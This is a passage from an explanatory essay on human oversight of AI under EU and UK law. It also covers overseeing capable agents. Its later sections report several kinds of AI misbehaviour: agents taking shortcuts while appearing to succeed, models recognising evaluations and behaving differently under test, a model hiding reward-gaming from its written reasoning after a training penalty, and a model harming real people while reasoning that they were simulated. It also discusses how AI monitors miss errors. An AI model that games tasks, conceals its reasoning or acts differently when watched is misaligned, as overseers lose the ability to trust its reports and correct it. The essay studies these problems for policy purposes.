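Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 14 lacks. Once the Official Journal lists a *harmonised standard*, the law presumes that a developer that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Standards for high-risk systems were running late when the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, and the delay was one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the duties.

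Other guidance can help in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, though following it doesn't create the same legal presumption. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and, under the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that it covers all the relevant biases and keeps up with new findings. Ideally, it would apply to deployers too. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but expect that few would accept the cost. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist verified by psychologists. The standard could also combine the two and require experiments only for high-stakes decisions.

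### What a claimant can demand

Under *Article 86* (European Commission), people can ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

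The school cook could use this right to learn which income figure led to the refusal, and might spot the double-counted wages. The article doesn't expressly cover the overseer's role, so the agency might not have to reveal that the caseworker confirmed the refusal in nine seconds. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a good reason for explanations to cover the human review, because the AI's role in a decision depends on what the human did with its recommendation.

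It is unclear whether the cook could use Article 86 today. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (FPF, 2026) shows that the Omnibus kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The agency could argue that it has no high-risk system before then, and that an existing system is exempt until 2030.

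Anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the public bodies that enforce it. Under Article 85, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties* (Eduverse), the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but it doesn't have to decide the complainant's own case. *Recital 170* (European Commission) refers to the remedies that EU and national law already provide. The cook would still need an ordinary benefits appeal to get the money.

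### Token involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

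Because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, organisations have a reason to add a token human. If a caseworker's click were enough to escape the article, claimants would lose its protections and get nothing in return. European data protection authorities rejected such token involvement in guidelines revised in 2018. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

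In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Lenders decided whether to grant loans, but the Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because the Court considers the whole process and not just who has the formal power to decide.

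The authorities' questions about competence, authority and data are a better test of whether a human "draws strongly" on an AI's output than how often the human agrees with it, because a careful reviewer of an accurate AI would also usually agree. Seeded errors could help to answer those questions.

The Court also strengthened the right to an explanation in 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

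These rules may change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate package on data. According to the law firm Freshfields, the package is still under negotiation, with agreement likely in the first half of 2027.

### Human review on request in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 but has relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records that matter for disability benefits. Token human involvement is not enough to avoid these rules, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

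This approach allows second-degree oversight to replace first-degree oversight. If an AI wrongly refuses 500 claimants and a fifth of them ask for a review, even a reviewer who catches every error can help only 100. Caseworkers who check every refusal and catch 60% of the errors would help 300, without any of them having to ask. But with review on request, the claimant can point to the mistake and the agency can spend longer on each file. The agency also doesn't have to pretend that a person has checked every decision.

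### Who pays when oversight fails

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI sue those at fault. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The gap Laux noticed was in this proposal. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

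The new Product Liability Directive survived and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes developers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. Courts must presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. So a patient injured by a medical AI might benefit from showing that it lacked a required stop function. The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a doctor should have caught the error, which helps protect against moral crumple zones.

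But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the school cook couldn't use it to recover a wrongly refused benefit.

For other losses, people depend mainly on national law, which usually requires them to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Causation is harder to prove where human oversight performs badly. Suppose a caseworker skimmed the cook's file, and a court asks whether a careful review would more likely than not have caught the mistake. The answer is yes if careful caseworkers catch 60% of such errors but no if they catch only 40%, in which case the cook may lose even though the caseworker barely looked. An agency with poor oversight could therefore be less likely to owe damages than one with good oversight.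 Courts in some countries demand greater certainty, which would make the claim harder still. The cook would also need to know the hit rate to prove causation this way, and the agency has no express duty under EU law to measure it.

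## Can trust stay justified when the AI outperforms its overseers?

The AI Act requires overseers who can reverse a system's output, but it doesn't specify when they should. Deciding that gets harder as AI improves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an essay arguing that better AI can weaken oversight, shows how quickly AI has overtaken experts on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%.

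Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers are right 91% of the time when they decide claims alone, and its AI is right 95% of the time. If a caseworker and the AI disagree about whether to approve a claim, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy and b the caseworker's. Both figures include the files that the two get right together, so subtracting one from the other leaves only disagreements:

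a − b = share of files only the AI gets right − share only the caseworker gets right

The AI is therefore right in most disagreements whenever it is more accurate overall. In 10,000 files, it would be right in 400 more disagreements than the caseworker. A caseworker who overrode the AI at every disagreement would reduce accuracy to 91%, leaving claimants worse off than if the AI had decided alone.

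This is a good argument against overriding on general judgment, but it treats all disagreements alike. A caseworker who sees the school cook's wages listed twice has specific evidence that this recommendation is wrong, and the AI's average accuracy does little to weaken it. A vague feeling that the refusal is harsh is much weaker evidence. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an override needs evidence that is at least 99 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. So an override can still deserve trust when the AI is better on average, but only if the caseworker has evidence that strong. Such evidence will also become rarer as the AI improves, which makes it harder for review to do at least as much good as harm.

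### When checking is easier than producing

A person can sometimes check work that they could not have done. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) bases a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks people want AI to do, evaluating results is easier than producing them.

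Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case where trust can stay justified. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is just as strict when the proof comes from an AI that nobody understands. The program will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

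Few decisions about people come with such a check:

| Task | What checking involves | Is checking easier than producing? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in a proof assistant | The program checks each step and a person reads the statement | Yes |
| Add up the income in a claimant's file | Compare each entry with its payslip | Yes, for the entries that are there |
| Write software | Run tests and read the code | Partly, since tests cover only some faults |
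| Summarise a long file | Read the whole file to see what is missing | Hardly |
| Decide whether two people live as a couple | Weigh the same evidence again | No |

Omissions are the main difficulty in the middle of the table. If the agency's AI cited a page for every figure behind a refusal, a caseworker could check each one in seconds, but would still have to search the whole file for a payment the AI had left out.

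A correct result can also come from an unacceptable method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests *AI agents*, systems that plan how to reach a goal and carry out the plan with software tools. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. In one case, a plot looked plausible although its labels were off by one frame. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that overseers therefore need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced. At the benefits agency, an AI that refused the right claims but used claimants' nationality to pick them would pass any check of outcomes alone.

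### Too many actions to review

Passi (2025) argued in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of AI agents is currently infeasible. An agent can misinterpret the goal, make a bad plan or carry the plan out badly. Its actions are hard to observe, and whether an action is acceptable depends on context.

This problem gets worse as the number of actions to review grows. Suppose the agency replaces its recommendation software with an agent that takes 40 actions on each claim, such as requesting a document or changing a record. A caseworker who approves every action on 35 claims in a seven-hour day has 18 seconds per action. If the agent handles 500 claims a day, the caseworker has just over a second per action.

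People cope with such numbers by looking less closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites research on experienced software developers, who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they had to check a long list of the agent's steps.

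Overseers can't always wait until after an agent has acted to step in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work when agents act faster than people can follow or do things nobody can undo. The agency can restore a record an agent changed last night, but it can't restore a tenancy that a claimant lost because the rent went unpaid.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma. People who intervene in each action destroy the autonomy that made the agent worth using, but if they look only at patterns across many actions, they may recognise a harmful pattern after the harm has happened. Passi and Singh note that people grow complacent about systems that nearly always work, so a more reliable agent doesn't necessarily make the dilemma easier.

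### Losing the skill to oversee

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when they must. The World Economic Forum essay describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the feel for strategic omissions that comes from drafting contracts. New staff may be worse off, since they may never acquire the skill.

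The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without the AI, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

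The study can't show that the AI caused the drop. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, perhaps searching less actively after getting used to a prompt on the screen. The study also measured how doctors performed without AI, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

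Still, the drop is large enough to take seriously. If the caseworkers' hit rate fell by the same proportion, they would catch about 47% of the AI's errors instead of 60%. Among 500 wrong recommendations, they would miss about 64 more. The agency wouldn't notice this from its override figures, because fewer overrides would look like evidence that the AI had improved.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference explains why overseeing an agent takes more concentration, but it doesn't show that the loss of skill is permanent. Much of the paper's other evidence comes from users' own reports and early studies,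 so the size of the effect in ordinary offices is still unknown.

### Overseers who depend on AI

If people can't read everything an agent does, they can have another AI read it first. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that it is now common to use a language model as a monitor to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

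This can help a lot. Suppose 100 of the agency's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 5% of the right ones. Caseworkers then review 585 files instead of 10,000. If they still correct 60% of the wrong recommendations they review and wrongly override 4% of the right ones, they fix 54 errors and create about 20. That leaves 66 errors, compared with 100 if they review nothing and 436 if they review every file. Review now reduces errors instead of adding them, mainly because caseworkers see far fewer correct recommendations that they could wrongly override.

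But no person looks at the errors the monitor misses. If the monitor is built on the same model as the system it checks, it may well miss the same errors. Suppose it flags only 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Caseworkers would fix 24 errors and still create 20, so the arrangement would barely improve on the AI alone. They might also feel more confident, since a second system has apparently cleared every file they don't see.

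Claimants now depend on the monitor as much as on the caseworker, and the agency owes them the same kind of evidence about both. An auditor can also test the monitor with seeded errors, as long as these include mistakes the first AI actually makes. Such evidence is still scarce for monitors of advanced agents. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

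### When tests say less about the AI

Overseers who can't judge each output have to rely more on tests of the whole system. They then have to assume that the system behaves the same way in use as it does during testing, and that assumption is getting weaker for the most capable models.

In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than it had expected. One finding was that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The article adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

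A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the test results were wrong. In its own audit, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases where awareness of a test did shape a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of its transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Without those estimates, we can't tell how much to discount a good result.

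If a system passes 1,000 test cases without a failure, the tester can normally rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. But if the system behaves differently under test, that limit applies only to tests, and running more of them won't show how often the system fails in actual use.

Bad test results keep more of their value as evidence than good ones do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model acted against real people during an AISI security evaluation. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently took the harmful action in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence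 even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it has been one of the best ways to find out what a system is doing. But developers can damage this reasoning in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of the model's attempts to game its task that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

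Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The same failure occurs when caseworkers are rewarded for what their log shows, and it lists every document as opened whether or not they opened it. The penalized run was not part of any production model, and one small run can't show how common the problem is.

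These worries apply to agents built on advanced language models, which are also the systems whose individual actions people are least able to check. They do not apply to software that scores a claim from a fixed set of entries, because it writes no reasoning and cannot recognise a test.

### Limits on the whole system

One response is to have people set limits in advance and then review the system's performance, rather than oversee each decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would let an agent do routine work without approval within declared limits, and pause it for review when the stakes are high or something unusual happens. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also has people contribute before the agent acts, and argues that this can still count as oversight under Article 14. Passi and Singh support limits on what an agent may access, spend or do without permission, but also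 want organisations to have audit rights, and people with the time and authority to stop an agent.

At the benefits agency, the limits might let the agent approve claims by itself but cap its refusals at 50 a day. If a fault made 5% of refusals wrong, about 12 or 13 claimants would be wrongly refused in a five-day week. A weekly check of 60 refusals would have roughly a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors, but the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

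Such limits do well on authority and evidence, because people can enforce a cap however clever the agent is, and can measure the results. They do less for individual claimants. A refusal can fall within every limit without any person having judged the case, so claimants need an appeal that is easy to use. Whoever sets the limits also has to know benefits work well enough to foresee how it can go wrong. Passi and Singh found that scientists struggled to decide how much to specify in advance, because sparse instructions left the agent to make poor assumptions, while writing exhaustive ones meant doing much of the agent's work themselves.

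### Keeping people in practice

That is the best argument for deliberately preserving overseers' skills. The World Economic Forum essay compares overseers with pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and calls for institutions to require practice without AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose the same, and also propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted work.

Practice on open claims can harm claimants. If caseworkers decided one claim in ten without the AI, they would make about 90 mistakes in every 1,000 of those claims, where the AI would have made 50. Practice on closed claims avoids this harm and also lets caseworkers find out whether they were right. It takes staff time, but that burden should fall on the agency rather than on claimants.

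Overseers who keep their skills are more competent, and claimants have better reason to trust an appeals officer who still decides claims from scratch. But practice can't make overseers match an AI that is better than they are, or give them time to read 20,000 actions a day. Preserving skill makes most sense for the people who set limits, investigate faults and hear appeals. Asking every caseworker to stay as good as the AI would be expensive and probably futile.

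### Human authority at a cost in accuracy

Some people would keep humans in charge even if they made more mistakes than the AI. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy when citizens cannot take part in them or understand them, even if algorithms produce better outcomes. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* raises a related concern about agents, and notes that existing frameworks mainly evaluate properties of the system, such as its reliability. A system could score well on all of these even if nobody had exercised judgment or could answer for the result.

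The legal scholar Aziz Huq took nearly the opposite view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), arguing that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. His argument is strong when the mistakes are serious. At the agency, insisting on human decisions would give 400 more people in every 10,000 the wrong result, and the legitimacy of the process wouldn't help them pay their rent.

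Legitimacy is a reason to have a person who can listen, explain and change the outcome, but it doesn't make that person competent. A caseworker who has one second per file can't do any of those three things. The agency could honour the principle with far fewer errors by letting elected representatives decide what counts as a fair refusal and having people hear every appeal. If citizens also want humans to make the first decision, that is a reasonable choice, but they should know how many extra errors to expect. Claimants should have a large say because the errors will fall on them.

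### Not deploying what people cannot oversee

The strictest answer is not to use such systems. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people increase as they hand over more control. Green's proposal would have a similar effect case by case, by barring an agency from adopting an algorithm unless it can show that its overseers can do their job. Passi and Singh don't call for a ban, but they hold that nobody should be held accountable for supervising a system that its builders did not design for oversight.

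This is the only answer under which claimants never have to trust an arrangement without grounds. But the existing process may be worse. A backlog of claims leaves people without money too, and caseworkers make mistakes that nobody measures. How well an agent can be overseen is also a matter of degree and depends on its use. The agency might have no good way to oversee an agent that stops payments, but could easily oversee the same agent if it only collects documents and a person can reverse anything it does.

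The case for refusal is therefore strongest when an error does irreversible harm, checking a decision is no easier than making it, and tests of the system no longer predict how it behaves in use. Such a system might still make fewer mistakes than an agency's staff. But without trustworthy tests the agency could hardly know this, and it could not honestly tell claimants that a human overseer would protect them.
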